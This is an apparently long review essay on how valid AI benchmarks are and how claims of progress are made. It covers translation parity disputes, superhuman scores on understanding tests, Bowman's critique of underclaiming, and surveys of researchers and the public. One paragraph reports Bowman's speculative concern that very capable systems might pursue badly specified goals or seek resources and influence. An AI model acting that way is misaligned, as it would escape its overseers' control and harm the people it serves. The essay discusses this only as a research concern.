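Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) found in *Attaining the Unattainable?* that about half of the "Chinese" sentences in the test set had originally been English. Someone had translated them into Chinese for an earlier competition, and Microsoft's system then translated them back. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, which makes it easier to translate again.

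Toral and colleagues asked five evaluators to rank three translations of each sentence, with the sentences before and after it visible. On text originally written in Chinese, the human translation scored 1.94 on a scale derived from the rankings and Microsoft's system scored 1.20, a significant difference. On text originally written in English, the system scored slightly higher than the human translation, 1.06 to 0.77, but the difference was not significant. Toral and colleagues also reanalysed Microsoft's own ratings and found a small human advantage on the originally Chinese sentences. Of their own five evaluators, the two professional translators clearly preferred the human version, while the three bilingual evaluators without translation training showed no significant preference.

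The original result therefore supports only the narrower claim that bilingual crowd workers who rated single sentences from the news, half of them originally translated from English, could not tell this system's quality from that of one professional translation. Microsoft overclaimed in its paper, but it had still made considerable progress. The crowd workers gave Google's public translation service an average of only 54.1, and Toral and colleagues also ranked it far below Microsoft's system.

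The dispute continued in 2020 with *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, which concerned claims from a 2019 translation competition, and *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation*.

### Superhuman scores on understanding tests

Claims that systems are better than people depend even more on how well researchers measured the people. Declerck and colleagues examined this for SQuAD and SuperGLUE. The best systems outscored the human baseline on both versions of SQuAD and on six of the ten SuperGLUE tests, one of them by 7.8 points.

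On six of the ten SuperGLUE tests, systems answered every question, while the human score came from a random sample of 100. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, that sample was 3% of the test. The human score was 89.0%, and the best of the leading systems scored 92.4%. The human score has a standard error of about 3.1 points, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 83% to 95% and includes the system's score. The "superhuman" result on this test could be due to which 100 questions people happened to get.

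Pay and preparation also varied. Workers earned about $3.60 an hour for one test and $23.75 for several others. On MultiRC, where each answer is either true or false, people got 18.2% wrong, which suggests carelessness, faulty labels or both. One MultiRC item asks what affects changes in an object's motion. In the official answers, "Mass of the object" is true and "The object's mass" is false, so anyone who answers consistently must lose a point. A system can learn such quirks from thousands of training examples, but an annotator sees only a few dozen, which is too few to learn them.

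One feature of these comparisons, however, favoured the humans. On most of the SuperGLUE tests, the human score was the majority vote of several annotators, which is usually more accurate than a typical annotator's answer. If a system really beats that score, the label "human" understates what it has achieved.

Declerck and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not show superhuman performance. They add that without properly designed comparisons "we cannot even claim the opposite", namely that humans are still better. A critic who cited their paper as evidence that people still read better than machines would therefore be underclaiming.

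### Comparisons with people in 2025 and 2026

Translation now has much better comparisons, mainly because of WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, which organises competitions between systems. In some of its evaluations, annotators mark individual errors in both human and machine translations and grade their severity. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) collected the results. In 2022 and 2023, a human translation ranked first in five of the six language pairs with the necessary data. In 2024, no human translation ranked first in any of three pairs. The human translation came 2nd of 15 from Japanese to Chinese and 8th of 15 from English to Spanish, and the two from English to German came 6th and 9th of 19.

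The human translations probably fell in the rankings because the machines improved. In 2024, between 19% and 42% of the human-translated segments contained at least one marked error, compared with 30% to 87% in the two earlier years, so there is no sign that the human translators got worse. This comparison is rough because the texts and annotators also changed. The rankings also compare machines only with the translators who worked on each test set, who may not have been the best available. Still, the evidence that machines match ordinary professional translation on these texts is far stronger than it was in 2018.

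WMT (2025), announcing a competition on specialist terms, described general translation between widely used languages as "nearly human quality" but said that the problem was far from solved in fields such as science, finance and law. The main competition that year used texts chosen to be harder. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes an evaluation of 60 systems in which professional annotators judged the output and the source texts were whole documents, as Läubli and colleagues had recommended.

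As machine translation improves, human translations also become less useful as an answer key. Comparing a system's output with a human reference, as BLEU does, makes little sense if the reference is the worse translation. Kim and colleagues tested this by deliberately putting errors into references. Replacing names with others of the same kind, such as one painter's with another's, reversed the order of up to 8 of the 36 pairs among nine systems. Kocmi (2026) announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task* that people would evaluate every system in the 2026 competition, with no preliminary selection by automatic metrics.

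For the newest translation benchmark, *Last Translation Benchmark*, Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) collected 3,456 inputs in 109 languages from people who had noticed what machines get wrong. Contributors could submit an example only if at least eight of ten machine translations failed and their own translation passed. One example is the English sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used a feminine word for "nurses" in their Czech translations, although the sentence implies that both are men.

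Such a collection is useful to developers because it shows them exactly what to fix. It can't show how often translation fails in ordinary use, because the contributors kept only the failures, and Zouhar and colleagues say they did not intend it to measure this. But someone could easily quote a low score on a test with this name as evidence that machines translate badly.

### The case against underclaiming

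Bowman, a researcher at New York University, warned in 2021 that researchers who want to correct the hype often make false or misleading claims about what systems can't do. Bowman grants that exaggeration is also common and harmful, and uses Microsoft's parity claim as a clear example.

One way to underclaim is to cite the failures of old models as if they were current. In 2017, Robin Jia and Percy Liang showed that an algorithm could alter SQuAD items so that they fooled leading systems but not people. Bowman compares the scores of the best system they studied with those of two later ones. The figures are F1 scores, and the last two columns show results on two versions of the altered test.

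| System | Year | Ordinary SQuAD | Altered test 1 | Altered test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

By 2019 the error rate on the altered tests had fallen by about half, but papers from 2020 cited the 2017 result as a fact about "current deep learning systems". XLNet still lost 20 points on the first altered test, but a reader who knew only the 2017 figures would have expected a loss of 42.

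Delays in research make this mistake more likely. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers from the analysis track of a 2021 NLP conference, all of them about models trained on large amounts of text. None studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT. The typical model was almost three years old. Careful analysis takes time, but the delay means that anyone who reviews the literature will be comparing the successes of new models with the failures of old ones. On one test of common sense in SuperGLUE, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a model with a very similar design, scored 96%.

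Researchers also underclaim when they treat an argument about meaning as an experimental finding. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. Bowman accepts this if "meaning" is the relation between language and the world outside it. But under that definition a flawless translation system could work "without meaning", so the argument does not predict how well any system will perform on tasks that involve only text. Other papers cited it as though it had shown that particular models rely on accidental patterns. One used it to motivate a new training technique that still trained models on form alone and so could not have helped.

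Adversarial test sets are another source of underclaiming. Their items are ones that a particular system got wrong, often because people wrote them for that purpose. Suppose a system answers 9,500 of 10,000 questions correctly and someone makes a new test from the other 500. The system scores 0% on the new test, but a second system that is equally accurate and makes unrelated mistakes would score about 95%. So the 0% doesn't measure how often the first system fails in general. Even a careful person could score 0% if the test's makers chose items on which that person's reasonable judgement differed from the majority's. Bowman therefore calls absolute scores on adversarial tests meaningless as measures of capability, and treats their use for comparing systems as a separate question.

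This criticism affects the thesis about disconnected impressions, because the "stochastic parrots" paper behind it relied partly on tests from which researchers had removed accidental cues. Bowman objects that one of these results came from data filtered using weak models, a form of adversarial selection that can distort other systems' scores by an arbitrary amount. The objection weakens that citation, but it does not affect the finding that classifiers could label many inference items without seeing the premise, because those scores came from the benchmarks' ordinary test sets.

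### What underclaiming could cost

Bowman's first concern is credibility. Some researchers may play down a system's abilities to discourage companies from using it. But a company that can see the system working will stop trusting researchers who say that it doesn't understand language. It may then ignore them when they warn, correctly, that the same system treats people unfairly because of their race or gender. Many systems are useful to the companies that run them and harmful to someone else, so saying that they don't work is a poor way to argue against them.

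The other concern is that governments and researchers can't plan for the effects of language technology if they are wrong about what systems can already do. Bowman expected the technology to transform education, medicine, law and other services over the following years or decades, and to make surveillance and misinformation more effective. Anyone who judged the state of common-sense reasoning in 2021 from studies of BERT would have started a forecast from chance level when the best score was already 96%.

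Bowman also discusses more speculative dangers from much more capable systems. Such systems might give great power to the organisations that own them, pursue badly specified goals, or seek resources and influence because these help with almost any goal. The dangers may be hard to see in advance because researchers can't directly inspect how the models work. Bowman considers none of these arguments conclusive, but thinks even a small chance of catastrophe justifies a serious response. If the fears are mistaken, an accurate account of current abilities would help to show that too.

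Bowman's paper proposes better forecasting as one remedy. Researchers had found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between a model's size and its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Bowman points out that these laws mostly predicted loss, not the abilities people care about. Reliable forecasts of abilities would give researchers something to check new claims against and time to design tests before the next models arrive.

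Bowman also proposes that anyone who reports a model's failure on a test should say what kind of model it was, whether it was much less capable than the best available, and whether someone had designed the test to trick it or a similar model. The rule doesn't extend to successes, because developers deliberately carry them over to the next generation of models and try to get rid of failures. An old success is therefore more likely than an old failure to hold for current systems.

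The paper makes a convincing case that underclaiming happens, and its argument about adversarial tests relies on logic. It offers less evidence of how common the problem is, only selected citations and a sample of ten papers. The harms it describes are predictions about how companies and governments would react, which Bowman did not test. Exaggeration may do more damage than underclaiming, and Bowman considers it most severe in company publicity and the media. But impressions of progress can also be too low, and critics who correct only overclaiming or only underclaiming will bias those impressions.

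### Measuring overstatement within papers

Bowman thought peer review already limited overclaiming significantly. James and colleagues have since developed a way to measure exaggeration in papers. They collected 872 papers from two leading machine learning conferences and used eight language models to pick out 10,641 claims that authors made about their own work in abstracts and introductions. For each claim, the models searched the rest of the paper for supporting text, tables and figures, then gave a score from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated).

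The models scored each claim once using only the paper and again with each of the paper's peer reviews. Seeing a review raised the score by only 0.028 on average. Claims that had looked well supported tended to get higher scores after a review, and those that had looked badly overstated tended to get lower ones. So, at least on average, the reviews revealed little exaggeration that the models had missed.

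To check the scores, two evaluators with doctoral-level expertise each rated 30 claims. Agreement between the models and the evaluators was 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is respectable for such a subjective judgement, but 30 claims per person is a small sample.

James and colleagues then trained smaller models to predict the scores. The best of these reached a correlation of 0.65 with the average of the original models' scores, up from 0.43 before training. They also gave it four versions of a claim, with the same evidence each time, about how a training method changes a model's internal representations of sentences. The version beginning "We formally prove" scored 0.85, because the paper contained experiments and no proof. A version with the words "consistent" and "clarifies" scored 0.6. A plainer description scored 0.2, and one beginning "Our observations suggest" scored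 0.1. Across the whole collection, the more overstated claims contained more words like "guaranteed" and "completely".

This is good evidence that software can detect exaggerated wording, but the scores can't show how often the field overclaims. James and colleagues included only papers whose reviewers had all given the same overall rating, so the sample isn't representative. Their method compares each claim with the paper's own evidence without checking whether that evidence is valid. A paper could accurately report a higher score on a benchmark full of accidental clues and receive a perfect 0. A paper that understated its results could also receive a 0, because the scale has no values for underclaiming.

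## What practitioners think of benchmarks and of progress

Researchers may privately believe something more modest than what they publish, so surveys and interviews are a more direct way to learn what they think. Those from 2022 to 2025 leave little doubt that many people in the field distrust benchmarks, but they provide much less evidence about whether this distrust affects anyone's impression of progress.

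### A survey on eight language tasks

Subramonian and colleagues also surveyed practitioners for the 2023 paper in which they made their claim about disconnected impressions. They recruited through Twitter, Slack workspaces, a technology company's internal mailing lists and groups such as Queer in AI and Women in Machine Learning. They expected about 100 participants but had 46 after removing spam. These included 32 academic researchers, 10 industry researchers, 7 people who worked in industry but not in research, and 6 who worked on deployed systems. Some people chose more than one category.

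The eight tasks were translation, question answering, summarisation, natural language inference, sentiment analysis (identifying the opinions and feelings in a text) and three more technical ones. Named-entity recognition means picking out the names of people, places and organisations. Coreference resolution means working out which expressions refer to the same thing, such as "Marie Curie" and "she". Dependency parsing means working out which words in a sentence modify which others.

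Subramonian and colleagues first asked respondents to rate how well the best current models performed on each task, so that thinking about definitions and benchmarks would not influence the ratings. Respondents then answered the questions below for each task they knew, using a scale from 1 to 6, which has no neutral midpoint.

| Subject | Question | What a 6 means |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | "How well defined or conceptualized do you think this task is?" | The whole NLP community has the same clear idea of the task's objective. |
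| Format | How well do "common formats of this task capture the underlying language-related skill"? | They capture it perfectly. |
| Metrics | How well do common metrics "capture NLP models' performance on this task"? | They measure everything people want to know about performance, and nothing else. |
| Data | What is the "quality of benchmark datasets that are commonly used to evaluate NLP models"? | The datasets have few or no errors and represent the skill accurately. |
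| Progress | How close are the best models "to learning the language-related skill underlying this task"? | They have already learned it. |

The last question is in effect about how far models still have to go. Suppose summarisation systems had improved from terrible to mediocre, while named-entity recognition had gone from 97% to 98% accuracy. A careful respondent would give named-entity recognition the higher rating for "progress", although summarisation had improved far more. Respondents may also have interpreted the same task differently. Subramonian and colleagues did not specify languages for translation, so one person may have thought of English and French and another of a language with very little training data.

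None of the eight tasks received a 6 from every respondent for how clearly it was defined. Respondents considered inference and sentiment analysis the least clearly defined, with ratings for each ranging from 2 to 6. Coreference resolution and translation seemed better defined to them.

Tasks with clearer definitions generally got higher ratings for their formats, datasets and metrics, though the association was weak, especially for metrics. Translation and summarisation were the main exceptions. Respondents thought that people broadly agreed on what these tasks were but that the metrics were poor. Most people know what a good translation should do, for example, but BLEU can give a low score to a good paraphrase.

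Respondents also tended to think that models were closer to learning a skill if they thought the task was well defined and its benchmarks were good.

### Do practitioners discount weak benchmarks?

This last finding is relevant to the fourth premise in the case for disconnection, that people do not discount claims based on invalid benchmarks. If practitioners were as insensitive as Ben in the invented example, their impressions of progress would be the same for tasks with trusted and distrusted benchmarks. Their impressions differed, so the survey contains no sign of insensitivity and, if anything, suggests the opposite.

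But the association could easily arise without anyone discounting anything. Some tasks have clear right answers, which makes them easier both to test and to learn. It is fairly obvious whether "Paris" is the name of a place in a given sentence, while two good summaries of an article may share hardly any sentences. Respondents who judged benchmarks and progress separately and accurately would then rate both high for named-entity recognition and lower for summarisation. The influence could also run the other way, since someone who finds a translation system impressive may conclude that the tests it scored well on must be good.

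The same people gave both ratings, so their general attitudes may have affected both. For example, a researcher who has spent ten years on parsing may think well of both its datasets and its achievements. Respondents rated only the tasks they knew, so parsing and translation were not rated by exactly the same people, and some tasks may have more enthusiastic specialists.

There were also only eight tasks to compare, and with so few, a correlation has to be above about 0.7 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Subramonian and colleagues describe the association from charts and do not claim to have measured it precisely.

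Few ratings were below 4, which Subramonian and colleagues list as a limitation of their scale. They were in effect comparing benchmarks that respondents considered good with ones they considered fairly good. This comparison doesn't show how the same people would react to a high score on a benchmark they thought was bad, which is when discounting the score matters most.

Even a perfect association between practitioners' opinions of benchmarks and their impressions of progress would concern perceived validity, not actual validity. Before the discovery in 2018 that a classifier could correctly label two thirds of SNLI's items without the premise, a researcher could reasonably have considered SNLI an excellent test and rising scores on it a sign of great progress. That impression of progress would have been too high even though it exactly matched the researcher's opinion of the benchmark.

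The order of the questions offered another way to look for discounting. Respondents rated performance before they had thought about benchmarks and rated progress afterwards, so lower progress ratings might have meant that remembering a benchmark's flaws made people more cautious. Subramonian and colleagues chart both sets of answers but do not analyse the difference. Such a difference would have been only suggestive, since a system can perform a task well without having learned the underlying skill.

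### What researchers think, and what they think others think

A larger survey, the NLP Community Metasurvey, asked NLP researchers directly about the role of benchmarks in their field. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports the results. The survey received 480 responses in May and June 2022. Michael and colleagues analysed the 327 from people who had published at least twice in the field's main venues within three years. They counted 6,323 such people, so about 5% of them took part.

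Respondents agreed or disagreed with a series of statements, strongly or weakly. They also predicted how many of their colleagues would agree, by choosing one of five bands from 0–20% to 80–100%. Michael and colleagues averaged the midpoints of the chosen bands. The percentages below exclude people who did not take a side.

| Statement, in short | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The field focuses too much on optimising benchmark performance. | 88% | 65% |
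| The field focuses too much on scaling up models. | 72% | 58% |
| Most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value. | 67% | 48% |
| Text-only tests can, in principle, measure how well a model understands language. | 36% | 47% |
| Scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important NLP problem. | 17% | 47% |

Hardly anyone seems to have been satisfied with the role of benchmarks, but not all of the 88% were saying that benchmarks are invalid. Someone can consider SQuAD an excellent test of finding answers in a paragraph and still wish fewer people spent their time trying to gain another half point on it. Michael and colleagues go beyond their question when they write in their summary that the community overestimates its belief in "the usefulness of benchmarks".

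The statement about text-only tests bears more directly on validity, but the answers depend on what people mean by "understand", which Michael and colleagues deliberately left open. Of the respondents, 51% thought that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense, but only 36% thought that text-only tests could measure understanding. Some respondents must therefore believe that a model could understand language without any such test being able to show it. For them, a higher score on a text benchmark would not be enough to show that a model understands more.

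The phrase "dubious scientific value" is even vaguer. Some of the 67% may have meant that much of the research is unsound, and others only that many findings are unimportant or would not hold in other settings. Michael and colleagues point out that the milder complaint also applies to other sciences.

In the Metasurvey, 57% of respondents agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step towards artificial general intelligence, which they could define as they liked. These respondents were somewhat more likely than others to think that text-only tests can measure understanding (a rank correlation of 0.28). Subramonian and colleagues found a similar association in a sample one-seventh the size. The Metasurvey result has a similar weakness to theirs, because respondents who saw progress towards general intelligence also tended to think that language models can understand language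 (a correlation of 0.42). A generally favourable attitude to language models could explain all of these opinions.

The sample was far from representative. Americans made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of the members of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main professional body, while people from Asia and the Pacific made up 8% of respondents and 26% of members. Nearly three quarters of respondents worked in academia, and 37% had heard about the survey through Twitter. People with strong complaints about the field may also have been more likely to fill it in.

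This last possibility affects the comparison with the predictions, because respondents were predicting the views of all active researchers and not just of those who replied. Suppose the average prediction was right and 65% of the whole field thought there was too much focus on benchmarks. To produce a sample in which 88% agreed, people with that view would have to be about four times as likely to respond as everyone else:

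(0.88/0.12) / (0.65/0.35) ≈ 3.9

That would be a large bias, though not impossible with a response rate of 5%. More probably, critics were somewhat more eager to respond, and the respondents also underestimated how common their view was.

### How people can doubt a measure they think others trust

Psychologists call it "pluralistic ignorance" when most members of a group privately hold one view but wrongly think that most of the others hold another. It can arise because people see what others do but not what they think. For example, ten researchers might all doubt that a benchmark measures reasoning, but report scores on it because they expect reviewers to ask for them. Each would then read the other nine papers, which treat the benchmark as a good test, and conclude that the other researchers trust it. All ten would then have good reason to keep their doubts to themselves, and their next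 papers would also treat the benchmark as a good test.

Michael and colleagues wanted to find mistakes of this kind. They give the example of a junior researcher who avoids an important topic, believing that the community does not value it. They also suggest two explanations for the surprise about dubious research. People critical of the field's standards may seldom say so in public, or their colleagues may dismiss those who do as unrepresentative.

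The 23-point difference on benchmarks is weaker evidence of pluralistic ignorance than it seems. Respondents predicted, on average, that 65% of their colleagues would share the complaint, so although they underestimated the size of the majority, they typically did not think they were in the minority.

The method also pulls predictions towards the middle. Suppose three in eight respondents correctly chose the top band, which counts as 90%, and the rest had no idea and chose the middle band, which counts as 50%. The average would be 65%, although nobody believed that most researchers were happy with the focus on benchmarks. Michael and colleagues mention this effect, and it is visible in the table, where the predictions range only from 47% to 65% while the true figures range from 17% to 88%.

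Still, guesswork alone would not explain why people think their colleagues value something they themselves do not. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* found the same pattern for scaling in interviews with NLP researchers. Many participants said that others in the field valued making models larger, but few thought highly of it as a research contribution. One mid-career researcher no longer wanted to "just push numbers" and was happy to leave that to graduate students. If established researchers think this way while their students keep publishing record scores, the literature will make the field look more impressed by benchmarks than it is.

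This could partly explain why outsiders might have a higher opinion of benchmarks than practitioners do. Journalists and officials can read the papers and look at the leaderboards, but they will rarely hear what researchers say to one another about them.

### Why researchers keep using benchmarks they criticise

In the same interviews, many of the 26 participants considered benchmarks necessary, which helps explain why researchers with doubts don't abandon them. Nearly all considered benchmarks increasingly insufficient. The interviews averaged 58 minutes and took place between November 2022 and May 2023, a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4.

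Senior researchers remembered that until the 1990s the field was small enough for everyone at a conference to know one another, and that researchers showed off new systems in demonstrations. One participant recalled the performance metric of those days as "Oh my God it does that?" People therefore formed strong impressions of progress without benchmarks, much as chatbot users do today. Benchmarks spread as the field became too large for researchers to rely on personal trust, and as DARPA, the American defence research agency and an important funder, began to demand measurable results every year.

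Participants disagreed sharply about whether this had been an improvement. Some missed the willingness to fund risky ideas that did not score well at first. They noted that neural networks, the basis of today's language models, had fallen out of favour under the new regime. Others thought that shared tests had brought people together to exchange ideas and had helped the field give up elegant methods that didn't work very well. So even critics of benchmarks may remember that impressions formed without them were also unreliable.

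Participants also used the word "solved" in different ways. Some talked about "solving NLP", but when the interviewers asked what "solved" meant, most participants made the narrower claim that a dataset or benchmark could be solved but an underlying problem rarely or never could. Many thought that solving a task would require matching humans, and that nobody could establish this without better benchmarks, metrics or definitions of the task.

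These researchers could evidently distinguish a benchmark from the task it represents, at least when asked, but in ordinary conversation they used the same word for both. Someone outside the field who heard that "classification was solved" would have had no reason to suspect that the speaker might mean only some datasets.

Some doubts came from experience with software. One participant described widely shared evaluation code that relied on an unstated assumption about its input format, which had led to "massively inflated evaluation numbers" on a well-cited dataset. Errors like this can affect the results of many research groups, because groups often use the same tools and assume that they work.

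Interviews like these reveal people's reasons better than they show how common each opinion is. Most participants worked at North American institutions, and all had at least three publications, so the study leaves out people who had just started or had given up on the field.

### How companies and policy analysts use the scores

People who have to choose a model for practical use have more to lose from trusting a bad benchmark. For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States in September 2024. All had used benchmarks in their work or decided against using them. Eight worked in research, eight in product development or related work, and three in policy. The group was more varied than the NLP researchers in the other studies and included a nurse and a venture capitalist.

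In all three areas, people used benchmarks to compare models. Bad results were more influential than good ones. According to Hardy and colleagues, a low score can stop a company from deploying a model, but a high score does not guarantee deployment. One research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" because it could end a project. A scientist working on a product described colleagues staying late to find out why a new version had scored worse than the last one. The same scientist became "very nervous" when others wanted to launch a product based on a benchmark.

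This asymmetry is reasonable if the benchmark tests something a model needs but that is not enough by itself. Suppose half of the models a company considers are suitable for its product, and suitable models pass the benchmark 95% of the time and unsuitable ones 60% of the time.

| Result | Suitable models | Unsuitable models | Chance that the model is suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 47.5% of all models | 30% of all models | 61% |
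| Fail | 2.5% of all models | 20% of all models | 11% |

The company can safely drop most of the models that fail. Passing raises a model's chances only from 50% to 61%, so the company needs further tests before relying on a model that passes. This reasoning doesn't hold if the benchmark often fails good models, for example because it rejects correct answers in an unexpected format.

One software developer described benchmarks as having less influence. The developer had "never seen someone launch or not launch" on the basis of one, even when the score was low, and had only seen colleagues make minor changes to code.

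Many participants in product and policy wanted to know whether a model was good enough, which they couldn't learn by comparing it with another model. Several therefore built their own tests. One researcher who studied medical uses of AI had found that scores on multiple-choice questions did not reflect how models performed in clinical settings. A chief technology officer knew of no benchmark for the kind of data his customers cared about, and his company relied on manual checks instead. A senior engineer compared benchmark scores to body weight, which is useful to track from week to week but a poor way to compare two people's health.

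People who developed speech recognition systems were much happier with their benchmarks. The usual metric is word error rate, which counts the mistakes in a transcript relative to its length. This is close to what users of a transcription system want to know, so a model that does well on the test is unlikely to do badly at the task.

Trust in benchmarks therefore varied with how closely they matched the intended use, as one would expect of people who consider validity. This is in one respect better evidence of discounting than the ratings in the 2023 survey, because these participants described decisions as well as opinions, and building a private test takes time and money. But they were reporting their own conduct, and people may like to present themselves as careful. The sample is also small, mostly male and partly recruited through personal recommendations.

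Researchers were more willing than people in product development to accept a higher score as a success in itself. One PhD student said that "the goal in academia is to just push the number higher." A correct ranking may be all that someone needs to choose between two training methods, so this student was not necessarily more naive than the product developers. But people outside research can be misled if they take a result that was good enough for that choice as evidence that a system will work in a product.

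### Do researchers think current systems are intelligent?

Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) collected 303 complete survey responses for *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* between November 2024 and January 2025, two years after the release of ChatGPT. Respondents came from NLP, machine learning, neuroscience, linguistics and other fields, and most worked or studied at universities. Only 29% agreed that current systems based on language models were intelligent.

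Højer and colleagues also asked which abilities were relevant to intelligence and which ones current systems lacked.

| Ability | Relevant to intelligence | Lacking in current systems |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation (handling new kinds of data and situations) | 86% | 54% |
| Adaptability (coping with new environments or tasks) | 83% | 55% |
| Reasoning (drawing logical inferences) | 83% | 59% |
| Knowledge acquisition (gaining knowledge and skills) | 79% | 44% |
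| Problem solving (solving specific problems in a familiar area) | 74% | 32% |
| Planning (anticipating events and organising actions) | 70% | 58% |

Far fewer respondents said that models lacked problem-solving ability in familiar areas than said that they lacked generalisation. This fits the distinction between doing well on a benchmark and having a broader capability. However, respondents who left a box blank may have thought the models had that ability, or could also have meant "I don't know", and Højer and colleagues think that researchers hesitate to say definitively what systems cannot do.

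Only 16.2% of respondents said that developing intelligent systems was one of their research goals, and this group was more likely to regard current systems as intelligent. The survey doesn't show whether their work gave them a better view of what the systems can do or whether they chose it because they were already optimistic.

The 29% figure also doesn't show that researchers had a low opinion of progress. Someone could think that language models had improved enormously and still not call them intelligent, perhaps because they think intelligence requires a body, which 23% of respondents considered relevant. Nor can the figure show a trend since the Metasurvey, because in 2022 Michael and colleagues asked a different group of people different questions, about understanding and general intelligence.

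Models have also changed a great deal since January 2025, as the results on the Remote Labor Index show. Bowman's warning about citing the failures of old models applies equally to old opinions about what models lack. Researchers who answered in early 2025 may have judged the systems of that time correctly, but their answers are a poor guide to what they would say about systems in late 2026.

### What researchers think the public believes

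Discontent with evaluation extended beyond NLP. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed researchers across AI for a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). It received 475 responses, two thirds of them from academics and about a fifth from students. 75% agreed that a lack of rigour in evaluation was holding back AI research, and only 8% disagreed. When asked for the biggest challenge in evaluating AI systems, 40% chose the lack of suitable methods, the most common answer.

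The report's chapter on hype, *AI Perception vs. Reality* (2025), chaired by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, comes closest to the thesis about disconnected impressions. Of those who answered its questions, 79% disagreed that "the current perception of AI capabilities" matches reality. But only about 171 of the survey's 475 respondents (36%) answered this part, so the 79% is about 135 people, or 28% of the full sample. The share among all respondents could be anywhere from 28% to 92%, depending on what the others thought. People who worry about hype were probably more likely to choose a set of questions about it, and the chapter warns about this self-selection.

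The statement does not specify whose perception it refers to, or whether that perception is too high or too low. The chapter concludes that respondents thought AI's capabilities were overstated, which is probably what most of them meant. It discusses exaggerated claims at length, and 74% of respondents said that hype was driving the direction of AI research. Still, someone who thought the public underestimated AI would also have had to reject the statement. The question also covers all of AI and doesn't mention benchmarks, so the answers can't show that test scores misled people.

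Above all, these answers are researchers' beliefs about what other people believe. Few of these researchers study public opinion, and many probably know it mainly from news coverage, social media and conversations with people unusually interested in AI. In the Metasurvey, NLP researchers misjudged the views of their own colleagues by 23 percentage points on benchmarks and by 30 on scaling.

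## What people outside the field believe

According to the 2023 statement of the thesis, impressions of progress may be disconnected from the validity of benchmarks "especially for nonpractitioners". Because "especially" makes this a comparison, supporting the claim would require measuring impressions inside and outside the field and showing that outsiders' impressions are further from what valid evidence warrants.

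Surveys of the public and experiments that test what people conclude from a model's behaviour are more useful than researchers' opinions about what the public thinks, which can't show what people outside the field believe.

### How well researchers know the public

Many of the researchers in the AAAI survey thought that perceptions of AI were wrong. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) checked guesses about other people's views of AI by surveying 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024. About half of each group estimated the probability that an AI system with subjective experience, such as feelings of pleasure and pain, would exist by 2034. They also guessed how a typical researcher and a typical member of the public would answer.

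| Whose answer | Actual median | Researchers' median guess | Public's median guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| American public | 30% | 50% | 40% |

Researchers thought the public was much readier to believe in such machines than it was. Their guesses about their own colleagues were even less accurate, so a low opinion of laypeople doesn't fully explain the error. Some may have answered 50% because they had no idea, but the other respondents had to name the year in which the probability would reach 50%, a question with no obvious middle answer. Researchers again guessed too early, putting the public's typical answer at 2040 when it was 2050. These questions were about experience, and researchers may be better at guessing what people think of abilities such as machine translation, but their guesses are still a poor substitute for asking people directly.

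### What national surveys measure

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, regularly surveys large national samples about AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,119 adults surveyed in February 2026. About half used chatbots, and about a quarter used them daily. Asked what technology first came to mind when they thought of AI, about three in ten named chatbots and one in ten mentioned robots or science fiction.

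These figures weaken the premise that people form their impressions largely from benchmark results, since so many can now try the technology themselves. But the other half of adults do not use chatbots, and most of them do not expect to start within a year. Their impressions must come from other sources, such as the news, other people or the AI summaries in search results, and benchmark scores could still reach them second-hand.

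Most of Pew's questions are about attitudes. About two thirds of adults said that AI was advancing too fast, and 2% said too slowly. People can say "too fast" because they think progress has been enormous, or because they think it has been modest and dislike it anyway. Concern also doesn't seem to follow capability closely. Models improved a great deal between June 2025 and June 2026, but the share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI was 50% at the start of that period and 52% at the end (Pew Research Center, 2026).

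### The same questions for researchers and the public

In 2024, Pew also put many of its questions to AI experts. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares 5,410 American adults with 1,013 people who had written for or presented at AI conferences. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. That question measures hope about AI's effects, which is different from a high opinion of what systems can do. The public was also more likely than the experts to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs (64% to 39%).

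The answers about particular occupations come closer to showing beliefs about what AI can do. Among the experts, 62% expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public. The public was more likely than the experts to expect job losses among musicians, teachers and doctors. So people outside the field did not consistently expect more or less of AI than the experts did. They also seemed no more naive about its mistakes, since 66% of the public and 70% of the experts were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from it.

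Dreksler and colleagues asked more directly about ability. For each of eight capacities, they asked for the earliest year in which at least one AI system would more likely than not have it. The choices were 2024 (the year of the survey), 2034, 2100 or later, and never, so only 2024 concerns present ability.

| Capacity | Researchers: already in 2024 | Public: already in 2024 | Researchers: never | Public: never |
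|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 40% | 59% | 1% | 6% |
| Perception and awareness | 41% | 25% | 2% | 18% |
| Motivation and action | 26% | 14% | 6% | 27% |
| Subjective experience | 17% | 18% | 12% | 24% |
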